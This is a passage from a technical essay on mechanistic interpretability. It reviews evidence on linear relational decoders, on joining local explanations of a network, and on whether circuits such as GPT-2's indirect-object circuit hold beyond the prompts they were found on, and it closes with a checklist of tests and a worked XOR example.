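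These results are from 2023 and from models that are now old, and later work has changed what they seem to mean. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation. A decoder for the gender associated with an occupation worked on personality traits too, and did better there than the decoder for traits. The decoders seem to extract broad properties, such as "gender" or "country", and not the particular relation that gave each decoder its name. (Christ and colleagues trained their decoders instead of averaging Jacobians, so this may not carry over exactly.)

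Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) give similar evidence for averaged Jacobians in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The decoder for capitals got 12 right. It still got 12 right when they kept its constant term but replaced $\beta W s$ with the corresponding term from the decoder for largest cities. The constant term alone got none right. So the averaged slopes were nearly interchangeable between the two relations, and the constant term determined whether the decoder produced capitals or largest cities. But *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that for relations between forms of a word, the mean Jacobian works nearly as well without any constant.

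Rohweder and colleagues found the same unevenness in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, where the decoder matched the model's answers for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They could partly predict which relations would work from what the subject's activation brings up under the neutral prompt "… is known for", without using the relation itself. The rank correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. A decoder can usually recover a fact that the subject is known for. Some successes overstate what the decoder recovers, because the test checks only the first token. Asked where people studied, the model began 54 of 91 answers with "University", so a decoder that always outputs "University" would match all 54.

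A failure of the averaged Jacobian doesn't show that the relation is nonlinear, either. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained linear probes to reproduce the model's answer probabilities directly and found linear relations that the averaged Jacobian had missed. The results depended on the model, the layer and the wording of the question. For instance, a linear probe reproduced Llama 3.1's judgements of a sentence's tense much more closely than Gemma 2's. A claim that "the model decodes this relation linearly" therefore has to specify the wording it covers.

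### Covering the domain with small regions

Averaging discards the differences between inputs. Anyone who needs those differences can keep every local explanation and use each one only where it holds.

In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) predicted the fuel economy of cars from eight features. A single linear model had a mean squared error of 10.81, compared with 5.25 for a flexible black-box model. Fitting a separate linear model for each car, with more weight on cars for which the black box predicted similar fuel economy, reduced the linear model's error to 5.59. The single model had given no weight to the number of cylinders, which helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient. Although these linear models explain the cars rather than the black box, averaging a network's slopes could similarly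 hide a difference between groups of inputs.

Covering a whole domain can take many local explanations. Suppose the inputs are points in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and each explanation holds within a radius of 0.2, measured by the largest change in any one coordinate. Each explanation then covers a smaller cube with sides of length 0.4. Three of these are enough to span one side of the large cube, so $3^{10}=59{,}049$ are enough to fill it. Fewer would not be enough, because there are 59,049 points whose coordinates are all 0, 0.5 or 1, and any two of them differ by at least 0.5 in some coordinate, so no small cube contains two.

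The count rises to $8^{10}$, or about a billion, with the radius of about 0.063 that a stricter tolerance gave in the earlier Taylor example. With a radius of 0.2 in 100 dimensions, it is about $5\times10^{47}$, and activations in language models have thousands of dimensions. Real activations don't fill a cube, which greatly reduces the number of explanations needed. If they all lay along one edge, three explanations would be enough in any number of dimensions. But someone would have to show that they all lie along that edge, which is itself a claim about the whole domain.

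Even a complete cover might not be a global explanation, which by definition must have low complexity as well as low error. For example, a list of 59,049 tangent approximations would predict the network's output everywhere, but it would be too long for a reader to learn much from it.

Learning theory asks a more modest question, which is whether explanations fitted to a sample of inputs will hold, on average, for other inputs from the same source. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, Nagarajan and Li (2021) measure this by borrowing. Draw an input $x$, pick a neighbour $x'$, and see how well the explanation $g_{x'}$ made for the neighbour predicts the network's output at $x$:

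$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(g_{x'}(x)-f(x))^2\big]$$

Here $N_x$ is a distribution over the neighbourhood of $x$. Their bound on this error for new inputs has roughly the form

$$\text{error on new inputs}\;\lesssim\;\text{error on the sample}+C\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the size of the sample, $C$ depends on how complex each explanation may be, and $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. If all the neighbourhoods coincide, $\rho=1$, and with 10,000 inputs the last term is $C/100$. If none overlap, $\rho=\sqrt{m}$ and the term is $C$ however much data there is. That is reasonable, because an explanation fitted to one isolated patch gets no support from data in other patches. In their experiments with neural networks on standard regression datasets, a reasonable choice of neighbourhood gave $\rho\approx m^{0.2}$. With 10,000 inputs, that makes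 the last term about $0.06\,C$, and halving it again would take about ten times as much data.

Nagarajan and Li say that their bounds become too large to be useful when the data is high-dimensional. Even a small bound would limit only the average error.

Auditing such explanations from outside is hard for a related reason. Suppose a bank sends each applicant a letter with a decision and a linear explanation of it, and a group of applicants compare letters to check whether the explanations are honest. An explanation can always be made to fit its own decision, so the group can catch a false one only if a second applicant falls within its range. With 59,049 equally likely cells, the group needs about 290 applicants for an even chance that any two share a cell, and about 680,000, on average, before every cell contains at least one. In 100 dimensions, an even chance of a single shared cell takes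 more than $10^{23}$ applicants. A researcher who has the network can check the explanation at $x$ in a few runs by choosing inputs close to $x$, but checking all of the explanations still requires testing inputs in every cell.

### Joining explanations where they overlap

For the absolute-value network discussed earlier, the explanation "the output equals the input" is exact from 0 to 3, and "the output equals minus the input" is exact from −3 to 0. Both give 0 at the input 0, where they overlap. Together they describe the network on its whole domain, whereas averaging them produced a line that was wrong almost everywhere.

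Wang (2026), in *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability*, asks when explanations of many inputs can, in general, be combined into one. His framework comes from slides for an April 2026 seminar at Sorbonne University and has not been peer reviewed. It borrows from sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how local information fits together. *Restriction* means that an explanation of a region of inputs also explains any smaller region inside it, once we ignore the rest. Two explanations *agree on an overlap* if they are the same when restricted to the inputs they share. *Gluing* is possible if explanations that agree on all their overlaps are always restrictions of a single explanation of the whole domain.

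Local explanations that predict a network's output exactly are easy to combine. For each input, we can use any explanation that covers it, and the choice doesn't matter because the explanations agree where they overlap. Combining explanations is harder when they are approximate.

Suppose a network outputs two numbers, which we can plot as a point. Its outputs in three regions are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The explanation doesn't distinguish the three regions, so it has to predict one point for all of them. For any two regions, the midpoint between their outputs is 0.5 from each. For all three, the best point is the centre of the triangle, which is $1/\sqrt{3}\approx0.577$ from each corner. If the allowed error is 0.55, every pair of regions has a shared explanation but the three together have none, so a team that checked its explanations two at a time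 would miss the problem.

Wang uses a theorem that Eduard Helly published in 1923 to work out how many regions to compare at once. In $k$ dimensions, if every $k+1$ sets in a finite collection of convex sets share a point, then all the sets share one. The acceptable predictions for a region form a convex set, such as a disc around the true output, so for an output of $k$ numbers we only need to check the regions in groups of $k+1$. With one number, the acceptable predictions are intervals, and checking pairs is enough. If every pair overlaps, then the interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, and all the other intervals contain that overlap. With two numbers we need triples, as the triangle shows. For probabilities over $k$ classes, Wang's bound is $k$ regions at a time, which would be 50,000 for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

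In practice, that number may matter less than it seems, because a computer can search directly for a point close enough to all the outputs. More usefully, the theorem implies that when explanations can't be joined, some group of at most $k+1$ regions is enough to show it. Wang notes that the result covers only explanations without internal states, and that the joined explanation may not be continuous, so its predictions could jump between neighbouring inputs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the joined explanation is simple.

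His other example is a counter whose internal state is a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3. A positive word raises the score by one, unless it is already 3, and a negative word lowers it by one, unless it is already 0. The counter outputs "negative" at 0 and 1, and "positive" at 2 and 3. According to Wang, a two-state explanation is enough on each of two regions that overlap at scores 1 and 2, but no two-state explanation works for the whole counter.

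If the first region has the scores 0 to 2, the second has 1 to 3, and both allow positive and negative words, then each needs three states. Two states are enough locally if the first region allows only negative words and the second only positive ones. Every word then leads to a "negative" report in the first region and a "positive" report in the second. The two explanations agree about the scores 1 and 2, and together they suggest that the whole counter's report always matches the latest word.

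That rule is false because a positive word at a score of 0 raises the score only to 1, and the report is still "negative". An exact explanation of the whole counter needs all four states, since 0 and 1 respond differently to a positive word, and 2 and 3 respond differently to a negative one. Every score and every kind of word appeared in one of the two regions, but the combination of a positive word and a score of 0 appeared in neither. A researcher who studies some components on one set of prompts and other components on a different set could easily make the same mistake.

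Wang leaves open how often any of this happens in real transformers. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) argues that a single dictionary of features may not be enough to describe a layer across all contexts. It proposes three obstacles to joining local descriptions, all of which researchers could measure in a trained network.

### Ten features on one curve

There is at least one good example of local pieces fitting together in a large model. Some documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is nearly full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this using only tokens, with no image of the page.

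They found ten sparse features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for the next. Taken separately, they are ten local explanations with rather arbitrary boundaries. But the ranges overlap, so two features are active at most counts, and one weakens as the other strengthens when the count rises.

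The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features sit at intervals along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features nearly reproduce all 150 averages. The ten features are therefore overlapping pieces of one curve, and the character count gives the position along it. Averaging works here, although it didn't for slopes, because the researchers averaged only activations with the same count.

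A linear probe can predict the count from the activation with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so it accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count. Someone who saw only this result might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the curve by changing the model's activations. Removing the subspace that contains the curve made predictions of line breaks much worse but had little effect on other predictions. In one prompt with a 42-character line, they replaced the part of the activation that represents 42 with the average for another count. The model changed its prediction about whether to break the line, as expected if it uses the curve to track its position in the line.

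The joined description also explains a later step more simply than the features do. The model must compare the current character count with the width of the line, and it represents both on curves. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset, and they respond strongly when the line has about that many characters left. A feature-based description would need a separate interaction for each pair of ranges.

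The researchers could draw the curve because they knew which variable to sort the activations by, and because a character count is easy to compute for any text. They say the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale. Their first attempt, with patching and probes but without features, made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The result covers lines of up to 150 characters in prose that they had wrapped themselves, so the explanation is well supported but only for a limited domain.

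### Whether the architecture keeps directions fixed

Combining explanations would be much easier if a concept always had the same direction in activation space. A researcher could find the direction on one set of prompts and rely on it for any other input. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture forces something like this.

In a transformer, the unembedding matrix and each attention head's value and output matrices are the same for every text, and they read the residual stream linearly. For a later part of the network to read a feature such as "France" through one of these matrices, the feature has to be where that matrix can read it, whatever the text. Saurez and colleagues conclude from this that any such feature occupies a subspace that doesn't change with context.

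The theorem, however, assumes most of what it concludes. It applies only to "communicable" features, defined as those that a single linear readout can recover *in every context*. That is, there must be one vector $w$ such that $w\cdot h(c)$ gives the feature's value for every context $c$, where $h(c)$ is the activation. This definition already requires the direction $w$ to be the same in every context. The open question is which features have such a readout.

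Some don't need one. Suppose a network keeps a feature and an irrelevant value, each either 0 or 1, in two coordinates of an activation. In prose, the feature is in $h_1$ and the irrelevant value in $h_2$. In code, they swap places. A third coordinate $c$ is 0 for prose and 1 for code. Two ReLU units in the next layer can always recover the feature:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-(1-c))$$

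This nonlinear readout equals $h_1$ for prose and $h_2$ for code. No linear readout works for both, because it would have to ignore $h_2$ on prose and $h_1$ on code. A researcher who studied only prose would find a direction for the feature that works there but is useless on code. Every layer of an ordinary transformer contains an MLP, which can read activations nonlinearly in this way.

An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports this objection. They trained a small transformer to do modular division, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the network learned a representation that a linear probe could read, though the MLP didn't require one. They conclude that a network has to represent features linearly only when the components that read its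 activations are linear. They also acknowledge that features that work through nonlinear gating, such as query-key matching in attention, may not have fixed directions.

Their evidence from language models is more encouraging as evidence about particular features. They compared a head's output for a word like "France" with its average output for descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the word's output was closer to the average for its own class than to those for other classes in 86.0% to 97.6% of heads, depending on the dataset. Using the words' directions to classify individual descriptions was less reliable. The best single head classified 83% correctly for five countries and 52% for six emotions. Both results are far above chance, but the result for emotions should be much higher if each emotion had one direction that the head could read in every context.

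The architecture guarantees that an attention head applies the same matrices to every text. A researcher who has worked out which direction a head's value matrix reads most strongly therefore doesn't have to repeat that work for legal contracts or code, but should still check that the earlier layers put the same information in that direction.

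## Testing whether a circuit holds beyond the prompts it was found on

Toxicologists feed a chemical to rats to find out whether it harms people. The inference works only if the chemical acts in people much as it does in rats. But to know that, toxicologists would seem to need a good account of how it acts in people, which would make the rat experiment unnecessary. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science.

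Steel replies that researchers don't have to compare the two mechanisms in full. They can work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare animals with people only at the stages where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats far more readily than in mice. The two species process the poison differently in the liver, so researchers can compare them with humans at that stage. If any earlier difference would show up at a later stage, researchers need to check only the later one. Both shortcuts rely on researchers already knowing where differences are likely and that nothing bypasses the stage they check.

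A researcher who finds a circuit on one set of prompts and applies it to another is also extrapolating, but within a single network. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the activations can differ. The researcher can run any particular new prompt and inspect every stage, so the extrapolator's circle arises only when the claim covers more prompts than anyone can run. The researcher then needs a reason to think the untried prompts use the same mechanism, and Steel's advice to look where differences are likely becomes useful. Steel's second shortcut is riskier in a transformer, because information can bypass any one component in many ways through the residual stream.

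### The indirect-object circuit

The head that copies "Mary" in the earlier examples has real counterparts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the tempting wrong one is the subject, "John". They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56. (These are scores before the softmax, and the difference between them is the measure in most of what follows.)

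The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together, the heads find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads do the same job by a different route, with the help of previous-token heads.
- At the final "to", S-inhibition heads read that record and steer later heads away from "John".
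- Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers take over if someone removes the ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences from the same template that contain three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's score difference.

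The researchers weren't satisfied with that result, because removing all the name movers from the network had reduced the difference by only 5%. They added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found some where the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original difference. So there was already evidence in 2022 that parts outside the circuit could perform some of its functions. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs, although the model couldn't do the task without the ones after the first layer.

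The circuit did lead to one correct prediction about new prompts. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary before the clause about John's gift, so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The error rate did not rise when the added sentence repeated John's name instead. However, the three steps leave no name to output when both occur twice, so they can't explain why the model was still right 77% of the time.

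### What the circuit does with two Marys

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such prompts. They wrote 200 prompts in which the correct name occurs once, 200 in which it occurs twice, and 200 in which it occurs three times.

| Mentions of the right name | Model's score difference | Circuit's score difference | Circuit divided by model |
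|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 |

On the new prompts, the circuit does the task better than the model. An explanation of the model should also reproduce where the model does poorly, so a ratio of 2.59 is a serious failure. A test that checked only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have counted this result as a success.

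The ablation causes this result. On the original prompts, only the second "John" had an important connection to the duplicate-token heads, so the circuit includes that connection and the test cuts those from all other words. With two Marys, the test therefore cuts the connection from the second "Mary", and the duplicate-token heads signal only the repetition of "John". The later heads then suppress "John", which happens to be right. In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

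Nainani and colleagues then restored the missing connections. Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's score difference down to 1.621, or 77% of the model's. For prompts with three mentions, restoring 20 connections brought it to 0.974, or 79%. A new search for important heads found the same 26.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of its heads, which keep their roles on the new prompts. The three-step procedure doesn't carry over, because "discard any name that occurs twice" gives no way to choose between two repeated names. The model's choice seems to depend partly on word order. It does better when the right name comes first, and one previous-token head attends mostly to whichever name came first. They leave explaining the rest of that choice to future work.

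### Searching for the worst prompts

All of these scores are averages. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from its model. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the two output distributions match and grows as the circuit gives less probability to the model's likely tokens. They replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from a second, "corrupted" prompt. For each of three published circuits, they tested a million pairs, made by combining 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones.

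| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring (naming the next parameter in a Python function's description) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than (completing "lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year) | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit did worst on prompts about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. For the greater-than circuit, a researcher could have predicted the worst cases, which had a start year late in the century and a corrupted prompt whose year ended in 01. Even in its ten worst cases, the circuit still gave the same most likely answer as the model.

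This test is harsher than the original because the KL divergence covers the entire vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues claimed only that the circuit accounts for the difference between two names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the corrupted prompt mention a different place and object, which the original dataset didn't, so some of the divergence could come from the model's other components passing on the wrong place or object. Even the mean divergence of 5.15 is large, so the test probably measures much more than the choice between "Mary" and "John". The concentration of failures around romantic objects is more informative than the size of the failures.

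They also calculate how many prompts are needed to limit how often large failures occur. If 1,282 prompts are drawn at random and ranked from lowest to highest divergence, then with 95% confidence, at least 95% of all prompts from the same source have a divergence no larger than the value 96% of the way up the ranking. A similar statement about 99.9% of prompts, with 99.9% confidence, requires about 31,000 prompts. Neither result limits the worst case or applies to prompts from a different source, and the dataset for the indirect-object task contained only eight objects.

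### Changing the test and not the prompts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single connection or an entire path
- which value to put in its place
- at which positions in the text to do so
- whether to destroy the right answer or restore it
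- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made all the same choices about how to test a circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads.

Miller and colleagues find that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to such choices, and they conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, mean ablation over sentences from one template removes whatever varies between them, such as the names, but keeps whatever they share, such as the grammar. So the indirect-object circuit did not have to detect that the sentence needs a recipient. The 87% measures how well it chooses between two names when the rest of the model already supplies the template, which would not happen with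 a legal contract.

How closely a simplified model matches the original can also depend on the inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal vectors, for instance by keeping only the few directions that account for most of the variation. The simplified models matched the originals closely on inputs like those in training, but less closely on new kinds of input, such as more deeply nested brackets.

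Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. On familiar inputs, the first varies between −1 and 1, and the second stays within 0.01 of zero. A method that keeps only the direction with the most variation discards the second number and loses almost none of the variation on those inputs. If the second number rises to 1 on inputs with more deeply nested brackets, the simplified model can't respond to the change, and no test on familiar inputs could have revealed this.

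### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

A researcher could avoid extrapolating by finding a new circuit for every kind of prompt. The new circuit will usually differ from the old one, but the network may still be using the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by changing only how common the words in the prompts are.

In the copying task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers drew words from four frequency bands, matched for word length, and from a mixture that follows natural frequencies, making five kinds of input. They found circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that deletes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt changes the output by less than a set threshold. They ran ACDC three times on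 each kind of input for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits look specialised when compared by their connections. The researchers used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. In the largest model, it averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is small, but in all five models it is too consistent to be chance. In the four larger models, rarer words also gave larger circuits.

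In functional tests, however, connections found in only one band also helped on the others. The researchers started with the connections that appear in all five kinds of circuit and added those found in just one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, while adding random connections raised it by 1 point. Across the models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band. In the four larger models, keeping the connections that appeared in at least three of the five kinds of circuit recovered at least 99% of the accuracy lost by keeping only those in all five. When the researchers replaced activations at the final position with ones from another band, the output in these four models followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when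 the replacement came from the same band.

Much of the difference between circuits comes from the extraction process. Circuits from three runs on the same band in the largest model shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet each worked about equally well on the other runs' prompts. When several routes can do the same job, which one the method deletes depends on small chance differences in the data.

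To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task in which one cue word means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from a memorised table". In six of them, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules depend on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped much less than repeated circuits for the same rule (0.21 against 0.79), and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

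A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the same five Pythia models also found that circuits differed in structure but mostly worked on one another's prompts. Only one model showed a clear advantage (1.9 points) for a circuit's own band.

The title slightly overstates the evidence. In the largest model, circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words, more than 20 points below the full model, while circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In the agreement task, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The researchers are probably right that the model copies rare and common words in the same way, but a circuit can belong to a shared mechanism and still leave out parts that matter on new prompts. The method also keeps or deletes each connection at all positions in the text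 at once, so it could miss differences in where the model uses a connection.

How researchers count connections matters even more. If they keep every output of any component with at least one connection in the fully shared set, instead of only the selected connections, accuracy rises by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. Most published tests keep every output, so a circuit can appear to hold on new prompts because the test keeps connections outside the circuit.

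Finding the same components on two kinds of prompt doesn't show that the circuit works the same way on both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who found that name-mover heads can keep their role across templates while carrying different internal signals.

### When overlap depends on a tie

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) examines how researchers decide whether two circuits are the same. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four tasks, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, need a single rule. Five others, such as proving "(p and q) or r", combine rules. They trained some models normally and others with between 25% and 90% of the weights forced to zero.

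Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, both after reinforcement learning. They listed the ten attention heads with the highest scores in each model. On proofs that both models got right, the lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by taking heads in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head out of ten. When they compared groups of connections, the index was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

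This comparison doesn't show that the two models use different mechanisms, because the heads in a layer have no natural order and renumbering them doesn't change what the network computes. Unless two networks started from the same weights and stayed close to them, there is no reason to expect head 40 in one to correspond to head 40 in the other. In an example that Sheng and Fu examine closely, the two models follow the same path from reading a premise to writing the answer, but use different components. The comparison does show that a high overlap can be an artefact. Even repeated extraction from a single model gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80, when chance alone would give 0.75 to 0.77 for circuits of that size.

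Their most useful result for extrapolation came from removing, in the 75% sparse model, the components that belong to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its separate rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. So a researcher who understood how the model proves "and" and how it proves "or" could still miss part of how it proves "(p and q) or r". The experiment used only one training run, and the drop in accuracy was small for some tasks.

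Sheng and Fu also report that the two training conditions with the largest gains on combined tasks had the largest shares of these extra components. Of those two, however, the condition with the smaller gain had the larger share (34% against 16%).

### From one model to another

A circuit in GPT-2 small matters more if other models solve the task in a similar way. Steel's circle applies more fully to comparisons between models, because the weights differ too. Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and found that a few heads again affected the answer directly, but some of them didn't attend to the two names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which followed the circuit through training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The procedure stayed stable while the heads that carried it out changed.

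*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on the indirect-object task. Destroying 80% of a model's performance requires removing two to five heads in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. The most important head is in the last layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model but in the first layer of the other two, so its location can differ even between models in the same family.

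Venkatesh attributes the concentration to an attention design in which several heads share the same keys and values. In the largest Qwen2.5 model, each shared set serves seven heads, so a single removal probably disables seven heads at once, and the counts for the two families may not be comparable. He acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, removing attention in the first layer also destroys the recall of facts, which suggests that this attention does some general early processing and isn't specific to names. (For facts, the paper gives inconsistent counts for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, one in one place and eight in another.) Showing that Qwen2.5 finds the indirect object as GPT-2 does would still take experiments on what each head contributes, like the ones on GPT-2.

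### Arithmetic by many small rules

Some behaviours may have no single mechanism that could extend to new prompts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that language models do simple arithmetic using neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as an operand or an answer within a certain range, and raise the scores of the matching answers. Together, these neurons explain most of the models' accuracy, though none computes the answer alone. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

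Rough rules can combine into an exact answer. For 36 + 59, suppose one rule raises the score of every number from 88 to 97, and another raises the score of every number ending in 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Only 95 satisfies both. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit.

A list of such rules can be a general explanation on a stated domain. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of 100 pairs of digits gives the last digit of every one. Each entry covers 100 sums, which is the kind of economy Kitcher asked for. The list also needs a rule for combining the others, which here is to add the neurons' scores. Without that rule, we would know what each neuron does but not which answer the network gives when two neurons favor different ones.

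The list of heuristics explains less than an algorithm would. If we knew that a model adds digits from right to left and carries, we could predict its answers for numbers of any length. With only the list, we can't predict anything about longer numbers until we know which heuristics respond to them, although we can predict that the model will go wrong on sums that few of the heuristics cover. So the list can be a correct global account of two-digit addition, but it doesn't support a claim about addition in general.

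### An order for the tests

The order below matters because a failure on new prompts is hard to interpret until the researcher knows how much the score varies on the original ones.

1. Extract the circuit several times from fresh prompts of the original kind. If the circuits differ but work on one another's prompts, the differences are noise, and the connections that recur in most runs are the ones to report. If they don't work on one another's prompts, the extraction has deleted too much or the prompts mix several mechanisms.

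2. Keep the prompts and change the ablation, for example from averages to activations from a single other prompt, or from whole components to single connections. If the score drops sharply, the first ablation was supplying something that the circuit lacks.

3. Change the prompts where the explanation is most likely to fail, and compare the circuit's output with the intact model's, not with the right answer. A circuit that does worse than the model is missing parts that help. A circuit that does better is missing parts that get in the model's way, as with the two Marys.

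4. On the same prompts, check the intermediate steps in the intact model. If the output is as predicted but a step is absent, another route produces the answer, and the explanation is wrong for these prompts despite its correct prediction.

5. Search for the worst prompts. If the failures have something in common, such as romantic objects, the researcher can look for the missing component or exclude those prompts from the domain. If they have nothing in common, the evidence supports only a claim about the average.

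6. Extract a second circuit from the new prompts and run each circuit on the other's prompts. If both fail, the network probably uses two mechanisms. If only one fails, that circuit is probably incomplete.

7. Try prompts that combine kinds already tested separately. A failure here points to components that matter only in combination, so the separate circuits don't add up to an account of the combined task.

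8. Look for the same roles, not the same head numbers, in another model. A failure at this step limits the claim to the first network without counting against it there.

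## Ruling out other explanations that fit the same evidence

Even if a circuit works on new prompts, other circuits may work on them too. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that two explanations fit all the evidence gathered so far but make different predictions about something nobody has tested. It can happen even in a network small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a network takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Each of its four hidden units, $u_1$ to $u_4$, outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if $u_1-u_2+u_3+u_4$ is at least 1.

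| $a$ | $b$ | $u_1$: $a+b\ge1$ | $u_2$: $a+b\ge2$ | $u_3$: $a-b\ge1$ | $u_4$: $b-a\ge1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

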